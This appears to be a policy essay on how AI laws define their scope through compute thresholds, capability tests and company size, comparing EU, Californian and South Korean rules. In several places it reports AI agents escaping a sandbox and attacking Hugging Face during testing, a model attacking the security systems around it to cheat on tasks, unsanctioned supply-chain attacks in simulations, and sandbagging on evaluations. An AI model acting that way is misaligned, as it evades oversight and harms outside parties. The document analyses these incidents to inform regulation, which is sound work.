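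The forecast is probably out of date because it relies on outside estimates of training compute, and those for Anthropic were too high. If the estimates for other companies were also too high, fewer models than expected will cross either threshold, and many that the forecast placed above 10^26 would fall between 10^25 and 10^26. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would then more than double the number of models covered. The change would be more expensive than it looks, but also more useful, because some of the added models will be among the best in the world.

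Some experts have instead recommended raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari describes as the most detailed technical defence of the EU's threshold, proposed raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. This makes sense if the aim is to cover only the few most advanced models, since more and more ordinary models cross a fixed threshold as chips get cheaper. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, but regulators would need to know how large that run was, and Anthropic's experience suggests that outsiders often don't.

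A compute threshold that rises over time is poorly suited to a danger that stays the same. A model that can help somebody make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a rival has trained a model ten times as large. Better methods reduce the compute needed for the same ability each year, so for this purpose the threshold should fall. If the compute needed for a given ability dropped by two-thirds every year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years to cover the same ability. A training run at that level would cost about $2 million, and the law would apply to companies and universities that are not now considered frontier developers.

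## Capability tests and company size as triggers

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, and a compute threshold is a proxy for that. Anthropic's disclosure showed how loosely compute can track ability. Lawmakers could instead test models directly. They could also regulate the companies that build them, as several states already partly do.

### How a test result becomes a duty

AI companies have capability triggers in their own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A High model generally needs strong safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

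A model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. Experts may then examine the model more closely. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs the evidence and recommends safeguards. Top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

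The hacking threshold first mattered on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later the company released the model with stronger protections and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

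The rating did change what OpenAI did, which is good evidence that a capability trigger can work. But the framework required more than a delay. OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. It gave Astra the rating four days later. Since the trigger is a judgement by OpenAI's own leaders, the company could get its safeguards ready before making that judgement.

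OpenAI can also change the rule. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. The 2025 version had promised an update before any model got that far, so the revision isn't a sign of bad faith, but a rule that a company can rewrite just as it starts to apply gives the public less assurance than a law would.

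California has given these private rules some legal force. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan that includes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California law therefore already has capability triggers, which each company writes for itself.

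A company's thresholds can differ from the state's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion in damage would count under the law but not under the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written with California and the EU in mind, uses the legal definitions of risk.

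### One model, several tests

On 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published an independent check on OpenAI's rating, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The paper describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's builders put it through a security review and did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one. AISI tested three OpenAI models with their hacking safeguards switched off.

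GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, broke into the test network on all 12 attempts (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. But no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so the results don't show how the models would do against a company that was actively defending itself.

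The security company Irregular got more mixed results from challenges on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on Hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

Suppose a law covered any model with "critical hacking ability". Astra would be covered if the regulator took that to mean breaking into Zero Energy, but not if the regulator took it to mean solving an Elite challenge. Both readings are defensible, and words like "many" and "well-defended" leave the choice to whoever applies the definition.

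President Biden's 2023 order on AI defined the models it targeted partly by their performance at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, such as enabling powerful cyberattacks. Bullock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that nobody can determine this performance with as much certainty as the number of operations used to train a model. In practice, the order used compute thresholds until officials could write technical conditions.

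California's SB 1047 briefly had a capability test too. A May 2024 version covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this clause with a requirement that training cost over $100 million. The change narrowed the bill, which had covered strong models trained with little compute and now exempted models that were cheap to train. The capability clause would probably have covered the Claude models that Anthropic trained with under 10^26 operations.

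A law that names a particular test has another weakness, because the test can become unreliable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. The company built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. If OpenAI was right, a statute that named ExploitBench would by then have relied on a test that partly measured what models had memorized. Regulators would need to replace tests within weeks, but Bullock and colleagues note that an ordinary US rule change takes from several months to several years.

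### How long to let a model try

A test's result also depends on how many tokens the tester is willing to pay for. An AI agent working on a long task uses tokens to plan, run commands and recover from mistakes, and most tests stop it after a fixed number. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of raising this limit.

One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Some of the models AISI tested finished it, but none did so with a budget under 30 million tokens. A regulator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have wrongly concluded that no model could do it.

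The effect is large on ordinary hacking exercises as well. AISI measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A law covering models with a time horizon above eight hours would therefore apply to these models if they were tested with the larger budget, but not with the smaller one.

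Larger token budgets make tests more expensive. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, one attempt costs $12.50 on the small budget and $250 on the large one. A test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each would cost $12,500 or $250,000. A frontier developer could easily afford the larger budget, but an agency that had to test 40 models a year would pay $10 million instead of $500,000.

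Luck also affects test results. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who made only three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing no success. According to The Decoder, a later version finished in six of ten. If the two versions were equally good, there would still be about a 13% chance of the later one finishing at least three more attempts than the earlier one. Ten attempts can show that a model is able to break in, but they are too few to estimate its success rate precisely.

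OpenAI's framework treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and the law should do the same. A successful test shows that the model has the ability, so it can trigger a duty. But a failed test may only mean that the budget was too small, so it shouldn't excuse a developer without evidence that a larger budget would not have helped. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result by checking whether larger budgets still extend what a model can do. A statute could require tests to meet such a standard without fixing the number of tokens.

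### Late tests and interested testers

Developers can calculate a model's training compute before training it, but Bullock and colleagues note that its abilities generally can't be measured until afterward. By then the regulator may already have missed some of the danger. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release.

OpenAI has proposed a measure that would be available sooner, because developers can calculate it throughout training. As summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company suggests that developers agree on capability thresholds and judge whether a model has reached them partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones.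 But skill at predicting ordinary text is only loose evidence of whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems, and the proposal does not set an exact threshold.

A capability trigger gives developers a reason to test less, because they usually run the tests themselves and finding a dangerous ability would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a perverse incentive. Less testing would also leave the public less informed, since it currently depends on developers for much of what it knows about these abilities.

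If the law makes testing compulsory, it needs another trigger to determine who must test, because it can't require every company that trains a model to spend $250,000 finding out whether the model can hack. Capability tests are therefore much more useful for deciding what a developer must do next than for deciding which developers the law covers.

Outside testers reduce the conflict of interest. In November OpenAI announced that it had let in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The arrangement is still voluntary, but it goes further than the 2025 framework, in which OpenAI promised outside testing only when it thought a release warranted it and testers were available.

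Compulsory testing would also mean more people running powerful models with the safeguards off, which is what OpenAI was doing when its agents got out. Independent testers face this risk too. AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its routine hacking tests, and in October it described the security changes it had made. Any law that orders such tests would also have to set rules for the laboratories that run them.

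Models may also perform differently in a safety test from how they would in real use, which OpenAI's framework calls "sandbagging". The framework's response is to either find a way of testing that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's capability. A regulator could also use such an estimate, but a developer would fairly ask what it was based on.

Tests of what a model is inclined to do are even less dependable. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Four weeks later, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, the shared components that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be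 right because the scenarios were different, but an official who had seen only OpenAI's would have thought Astra was the more restrained model.

### Designation by the European Commission

The EU's AI Act can avoid some of these problems. Its rules on systemic risk target models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

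Annex XIII of the Act lists seven things for the Commission to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and other tests, including how autonomously it works and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
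- the number of registered end users

No single score determines whether the Commission designates a model, so a developer can't avoid designation by scoring just below a cutoff. The Commission could designate a model like DeepSeek-V3, even though it used only about a third of the threshold compute. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the decision.

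This approach is less predictable, because a small developer can't know in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. The Commission also has to notice the model and gather evidence before it can act. The last two criteria measure popularity, so a homework helper with 20 million users scores higher on them than a hacking tool shared by 30 criminals. Popularity is a reasonable guide to harms that grow with the number of users, as Bullock and colleagues suggest, but not to harms that a single user can cause.

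A further difficulty is that the definition compares each model with the most advanced ones, which keep improving. This matters most for open-weight models, which anybody can download. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, these models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by six to ten months, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. If the 2025 lag still held, somebody would publish an open-weight model between March and July 2027 that hacks as well as Astra did at its release. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps, so this could take longer. The new model may not be among the most advanced by then, but it would be as dangerous to a hospital network as Astra was in September.

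The duties that follow a Critical rating, such as monitoring users, refusing dangerous requests and limiting access, would also be of little use, because a developer can do none of these reliably once strangers have its model on their own computers. A capability trigger for open models will achieve very little unless it takes effect before publication.

Such a release might loosen the rules for others. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and the company must announce it and remain more protective than the rival. Legislatures have no need to copy this clause, though a company's reasons for it are understandable.

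### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly define the scope of a law on frontier AI by company rather than by model. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. The figure is an illustration, and they suggest that a legislature could count only spending on compute, or combine several conditions. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

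Their first reason is that companies change more slowly than models. A legislator with no technical training can much more easily follow which firms are spending billions on AI than which training method produced the latest jump in ability, so the law would need updating less often.

They also argue that some of the danger isn't in any particular model. A developer might hire a saboteur, guard a powerful new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a reckless release. A hundred small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is far below any threshold. The Hugging Face attack fits this argument quite well. OpenAI's models did the hacking, but failures in the company's sandbox and monitoring let them out.

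A rule for companies also avoids a drafting problem. A law that requires a report for each new model has to define "new", which is hard because developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or selling, and report big decisions in between. These duties would apply whether the company called the result a new model or an update.

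Ball and Ramakrishnan draw a comparison with banking, where regulators supervise the bank as a whole because failures in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. The argument gives little guidance on how strict the supervision should be. They mention options ranging from publishing information to the continuous inspections that nuclear power plants face, without choosing among them.

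### Revenue lines, a list of names and SB 27

The states that regulate frontier AI have based their triggers on revenue instead of research spending. New York's RAISE Act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53, and Illinois also has a revenue condition. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. It applied to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

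Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors. But a company with high revenue, such as a supermarket chain, may not develop AI. The state laws exclude such companies by also requiring that a company has trained a frontier model, so they have the same weaknesses as the compute threshold.

Research spending is closer to the source of the risk but harder to measure, because the same chips may be used for research and for serving customers on the same day. Suppose a company spends $2.4 billion a year on computing to train and test models and to serve customers. If its accountants put the research share at 40%, it has spent $960 million on research and falls below a $1 billion threshold. At 45%, it has spent $1.08 billion and is covered.

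A government can also name the companies it wants to cover. In September 2026 President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. With a list of names, nobody has to calculate whether the accord applies to a company, and no company can get off the list by restructuring. But a new company isn't covered until it is asked and agrees, which makes a list a poor model for a binding law.

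California's SB 27, the companion bill to AB 1, concerns how developers divide their compute between projects. A rule on this subject has to apply to companies, because this division can't be determined from any single model. It could also cover the experiments done in developing a model, which compute thresholds leave out.

### Who would escape

The 2025 expert report that shaped SB 53 described thresholds based on general traits of the developer, such as company size, as mostly undesirable for AI at the time. Some large, established companies do little frontier work, and some frontier companies are young and have few staff. For example, Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product.

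Ball and Ramakrishnan published their paper three weeks after that report. A test based on AI research spending addresses much of the criticism. The table applies three tests to four imaginary companies.

| Company | Revenue over $500 million | SB 53's heaviest duties | $1 billion on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain: $40 billion revenue, $50 million on AI | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
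| Start-up: no revenue, $1.5 billion on AI, one model above 10^26 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Chatbot company: $5 billion revenue, $4 billion on AI, every model below 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Small lab: $10 million revenue, $60 million on AI, a model that hacks as well as the leaders' | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53 would still require the start-up to file the reports that every frontier developer owes, but not a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law does not cover the chatbot company, because that company has never trained a frontier model as the law defines one. The research test classifies both companies correctly.

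No test in the table covers small labs. Ball and Ramakrishnan find this objection more worrying than evasion and admit they have no very good answer to it. If only a few companies behind the frontier had a particular dangerous ability, a separate rule might cover them. If many did, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use such models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. Their most confident suggestion is to strengthen power grids, hospitals and other essential systems against attack. They think a rule for the largest developers would still be necessary then, since the newest dangers would appear at those companies first. That is a fair reply, but it implies that company size can't be the only trigger once strong models become cheap.

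Evasion through company structure looks more manageable. A developer could split $1.5 billion of research among ten subsidiaries that each spend $150 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with such tricks. Banking regulators look at which companies are under common control, and courts can disregard a sham division between companies. They add that an attempt would be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers. SB 53's revenue threshold already counts affiliates' revenue.

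Partnerships are a harder case than subsidiaries. Suppose a technology company with $200 billion in revenue owns 40% of an AI start-up with $300 million in revenue. It supplies all the start-up's chips and sells its models, but does not control it. An affiliate test based on control would leave out the larger company's revenue, so the start-up would fall below the revenue threshold even though nobody set out to avoid the law.

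Timing can have the same effect. Because SB 53 counts the previous calendar year's revenue, a company that took in $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not face the heaviest duties until January 2028, though millions of people might have used its models in 2027. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording is better here because it also counts what a company plans to spend in the current year, but an authority would have to see the company's budget to enforce it.

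## Laws that combine the triggers, tested on five cases

Lawmakers can combine triggers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has an output-based rule for generated content, a sector-based rule for uses such as hiring, and a compute threshold for powerful models. The EU's AI Act also combines all three, while California spreads them over several laws.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

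South Korea's Framework Act defines AI as the "electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", such as learning and judgement (CSET translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*). This definition would cover a chess program, but it has little practical effect because the main duties apply only to generative, high-impact and high-performance AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

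Those duties fall on businesses that develop and supply AI (developers) and businesses that offer products or services using a developer's AI (operators). One company can be both. People and firms that only receive such a product are users and have no duties, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim.

In South Korea, operators of generative AI must tell users in advance that the service uses AI, and must label its output. According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an operator may use a hidden mark if it also tells the user once, in a form people can notice, that AI made the content. A deepfake always needs a notice that people can see or hear, and a deepfake video must show a logo throughout.

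The EU requires the company that supplies the generator to mark its output. South Korea puts that duty on the company that runs the service, which often rents the model and can't build a watermark into it. An opposition bill would divide the work much as the EU does, with developers adding hidden marks and operators adding visible ones, according to Ahn's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026).

A system counts as high-impact AI if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area. The ten areas include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, school assessment, and decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, and the government can add more by decree. Companies must be able to explain a high-impact system's results, protect its users, arrange human oversight and keep records, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

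Under the guidelines of the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, a company first checks whether the use is on the list and then whether the effect is significant. Lee (이, 2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, applies this test to two hiring tools. Software that corrects typing errors in CVs only helps the recruiter, but software that ranks applicants effectively decides who fails. The software still decides if a recruiter only copies its ranking, and a screen with only an approve button is evidence that the review was a formality.

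Eichen notes that a ranking tool can fall outside the Korean category if a recruiter actually reviews the applicants. Human review can't exempt the tool in the EU, because the exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people. The same software could therefore be high-risk in Germany and exempt in Korea.

AI counts as high-performance if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it is state of the art, and it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. Its developer must manage risks throughout the model's life and report safety incidents, such as a loss of control, to the ministry within 24 hours. California's SB 53 is narrower, since it requires developers to report a loss of control only if it injures or kills somebody.

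A company that modifies such a model can also become responsible for it, for instance if fine-tuning changes the model's risks. Under the EU's guideline, this depends only on how much compute the modification used.

The Korean threshold may not have applied to anyone yet. In January the government believed that no existing model met the conditions, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Outside estimates already put xAI's Grok 3 above 10^26 operations, so officials either doubted those estimates or thought the model failed at least one of the other two conditions.

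### Eight months of questions

The ministry has promised at least a year without fines. During that time it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving a death or a human rights violation, according to Shin & Kim. Eichen notes that the ministry can still order companies to correct violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a large company.

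The record so far consists mostly of advice. Cho (조, 2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* that by September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online consultations, including 212 (46%) about transparency and 117 (25%) about whether a system was high-impact.

Companies asked most often about labels, but the high-impact trigger looks harder to apply. Many of those asking about labels wanted to know how to comply, such as whether a hidden mark is any use if they must add a notice anyway. Companies asking about high-impact AI don't know whether the duties apply to them. Fewer companies probably have reason to ask about it, since far more run a chatbot than make decisions about loans. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that the meaning of "significant impact" depends on one's point of view, and that binding law should settle it instead of a ministry notice.

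In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, Kim (김, 2026) reports another problem that the lawyer Kang Ji-won described at a seminar in November. A lender that builds its own AI to screen applications supplies its customers with loans, not AI, so it could argue that it is neither a developer nor an operator and need not even tell applicants about the software. Kang didn't endorse this argument but wanted the law to rule it out. Shin & Kim, by contrast, use a company that builds its own generative AI and provides loan screening as an example of a business that is both a developer and an operator. Leaving this unclear is a serious problem because loans are one of only two decisions about individuals that the Act names in that part of its list.

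Kang also asked whether the category includes insurance pricing, automated investment and personnel decisions after hiring. An insurer that can't tell whether its pricing is included has to either pay for safeguards it may not need or risk breaking the law.

In 2025, some critics found the draft rules too weak and others found them too broad. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argued that delays and a narrow reach made the regulation largely symbolic. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, from a think tank that favours lighter rules, called the labelling duties and compute thresholds blunt and said the definitions cover ordinary tools. Both criticisms have some force after a year in which companies needed legal advice about their chatbots and the ministry had ruled out fines.

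Ahn reported that legislators introduced nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate AI models that threaten national security or public safety, and this designation could work without a compute threshold. Others would require operators to limit what an AI agent may do, and add decisions about assigning work to employees to the high-impact list.

### How the EU's rules meet in one product

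Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, a software company builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants, and a retailer uses the tool. The model exceeds the EU's compute threshold, so its developer must assess and reduce systemic risk. The software company is the provider of a high-risk system, because Annex III lists recruitment. If the tool also writes a summary of each CV, the marking duty in Article 50 applies to the text.

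The AI Act requires companies to pass information down this chain. The model's provider must tell the software company what the model is for, which uses are allowed, how to integrate it, how large it is, what inputs and outputs it handles, and what kind of data it was trained on. Providers that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models also promised to answer further questions, normally within 14 days. The software company must then write the tool's technical documentation, including how it used the model, and instructions for the retailer. The retailer must follow those instructions and tell applicants about the tool.

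The software company and its suppliers must also have a written agreement on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. A start-up has little power to negotiate with a frontier developer, so it will usually get the developer's standard terms. It may get less information if it builds on a free, openly licensed model, because providers of those models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

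Some of the companies' work overlaps. The model's provider and the software company both have to document where data came from and test for harmful behaviour, although they test for different things. The software company checks the tool for bias under the AI Act, and the retailer may have to assess its effect on applicants' privacy under data protection law. The European Commission supervises the model, national authorities supervise the tool, and data protection authorities can investigate any of the three companies.

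Other problems are not clearly any one firm's responsibility. Suppose that in March the tool advances 30% of men and 27% of women, an impact ratio of 0.90. In June the model's provider releases an update that improves the model's programming and also happens to change how it reads CVs. The tool now advances 30% of men and 21% of women, so the ratio falls to 0.70.

The model's provider has met its duty if it has updated the documentation, which doesn't cover hiring. The retailer has the results but can't see the pattern, because with 20 male and 20 female applicants, the update means that about four women advance instead of five. The software company is legally responsible, and the AI Act requires it to monitor the tool after selling it. It could find the change by pooling results from many employers, if they agreed to share them, or by repeating its bias tests after every update. It could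 also insist on a fixed version of the model, though providers retire old versions. The Act gives the duty to the company best placed to carry it out, but that company depends on data from its customers and warnings from its supplier.

Korea's guidelines divide the duties on high-impact AI by stage. Developers handle risks from design and training, and operators handle risks that arise in use. The software company would have both sets of duties, because integrating a general-purpose model into a high-impact system makes it a developer. An operator that offers somebody else's system without materially changing it can adopt the developer's measures for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users, but it must still organise its own human oversight and record-keeping.

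The EU's chain of duties is also incomplete until December 2027, when the duties on hiring tools begin. Model providers have had to supply documentation since August 2025, though they have until August 2027 for older models. The software company can already receive the documents, but no high-risk duty requires it to use them yet.

### Five cases

The table shows how the three sets of rules treat five cases. The escaped agent runs on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The coding model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took 8.4 × 10^22 operations, below even the EU's guideline for a general-purpose model. The biological model resembles Evo 2, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations to train.

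| Case | EU | California | South Korea | General law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice in a phone scam | Covered: output rule, generator must mark the audio | Covered: output rule, if the generator has over a million monthly users | Covered: output rule, service must give a clear notice | Fraud |
| Hiring tool built on a frontier model | Covered: sector rule, from December 2027 | Covered: sector rules on employment and privacy | Unclear: sector rule depends on how far a person decides | Discrimination, data protection |
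| AI agent that escapes a test before release | Unclear: capability rule, but the Act excludes much testing before release | Unclear: capability rule covers the model, but the escape may not be reportable | Unclear: capability rule, but the developer may not yet "provide" the model | Computer misuse, negligence |
| Small open-weight coding model used for intrusion | Not covered: below the thresholds, and code needs no mark | Not covered: below the threshold, and the label law omits text | Not covered: below the threshold, and the intruder offers no service | Computer misuse |
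| Specialised biological design model | Not covered: not general-purpose, and not a listed use | Not covered: not a foundation model | Unclear: designs could literally count as generated content | Biological weapons law |

The labelling rules for the cloned voice apply to the company that supplies the generator. They do little for the person who answers the phone, because a hidden mark may not survive compression on a phone line and the victim has no detector. In the EU the fraudster probably counts as a deployer with a duty to disclose that the voice is fake, while in Korea he is only a user of the service and has no labelling duty.

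Ordinary law is much more useful here. Fraud is a crime in all three places. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission confirmed that restrictions on automated calls with artificial voices also cover cloned voices. Korea's special law on phone fraud lets victims ask a bank to freeze the account that received their money.

California has no list like Annex III, but two sets of state rules cover the hiring tool. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have expressly applied the ban on discrimination to automated decision systems. From January 2027, its privacy regulations will require many businesses to notify people before using technology that wholly or substantially replaces human decisions on matters such as jobs. An employer could avoid the privacy rule by having a recruiter make the decision, but the ban on discrimination would still apply. SB 53 would be relevant only to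 the underlying model, and only if training it took more than 10^26 operations.

It is unclear how any of the laws applies to the escaped agent. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but it imposes some duties before release, such as telling the Commission when a model will cross the compute threshold. Developers that have signed the code of practice have also promised to manage risk throughout development. A lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether the Act covers an unreleased model that escapes. In California, the state's view of the attack on Hugging Face suggests that a developer needn't report an escape that injures nobody.

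Korea's 24-hour duty fits the event best, since its list of incidents includes loss of control. But the Act defines a developer as a business that develops and provides AI, so a company could argue that it hasn't provided this model to anyone. A foreign company could add that the escape didn't affect users in Korea.

Computer misuse law is a poor substitute in this case, because it generally punishes people who intend to break in, and perhaps nobody at the developer intended to. A victim could sue the developer for negligence, but would have to discover the intrusion and trace it.

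In the case of the small coding model, the intruder intends the crime, so computer misuse law applies regardless of the tool used. The company that published the model has no duty under any of the three triggers. Labelling rules mostly don't cover code, intrusion is not a listed use, and the model was trained with 8.4 × 10^22 operations, about a thousandth of California's threshold. The European Commission can't designate it as a systemic risk unless it qualifies as a general-purpose model with capabilities close to the frontier. A small model could still be good at hacking if it learned from a larger one.

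The biological model does not meet the EU's guideline for general-purpose models because it generates neither language nor pictures. California's law counts a model as a foundation model only if its outputs are general. The 2023 US order, since revoked, would have covered the biological model.

Korea's definition of generative AI arguably covers a model that learns from natural genes to write new ones. In Eichen's paraphrase, the definition includes systems that imitate the structure of their input data to produce text, images "and other outputs". If it does cover the model, a company offering the model as a service would have to label the designs as AI-generated. The label would give a laboratory no new information and make nobody safer. Criminal law on biological weapons applies to people who make or keep dangerous organisms for use as weapons, which leaves the design stage mostly to voluntary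 checks on DNA orders.

### What stacked rules cost

Companies often warn that overlapping rules will keep products out of Europe. GovAI tested a version of that claim in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (June 2026), which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers used public sources to judge the cause of each of the 68 cases, and tentatively attributed 56 (82%) mainly to regulation.

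The regulation was mostly data protection law, particularly on training models with personal data. Audio, image and video features faced greater barriers than text. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, correctly named data protection law but attributed the whole 11% to it, although some delays had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power.

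The study is therefore weak evidence about laws that combine AI triggers, because data protection law applies to anyone who handles personal data, whatever the output, sector or capability. It also isn't evidence that the AI Act is harmless. The Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended. The high-risk duties hadn't started.

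The comparison between the EU and the UK is more informative. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how the law applied to language models. The researchers think this probably accounts for the difference. If they are right, part of the burden of a rule comes from uncertainty, and regulators could reduce that part without weakening the rule.

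Delays have also become rarer. The study found none for public releases in the first five months of 2026. Even before then, the UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a broad index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though developers there could use the model through Anthropic's API from the start. Meta withheld or delayed about 26% of its releases in the EU, which raised the average considerably. The researchers suggest that American national security policy may now restrict Europeans' access to models more than European regulation does.

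A count of delays leaves out the cost of compliance, which matters more to small firms. The lowest estimate for a high-risk product, from the German start-up study, was €216,000 in the first year. That would be 36% of revenue for a company with 40 customers who each pay €15,000 a year, and 1.4% for one with 1,000 such customers. These estimates were made before the duties took effect, and nobody has yet compared them with what companies pay.

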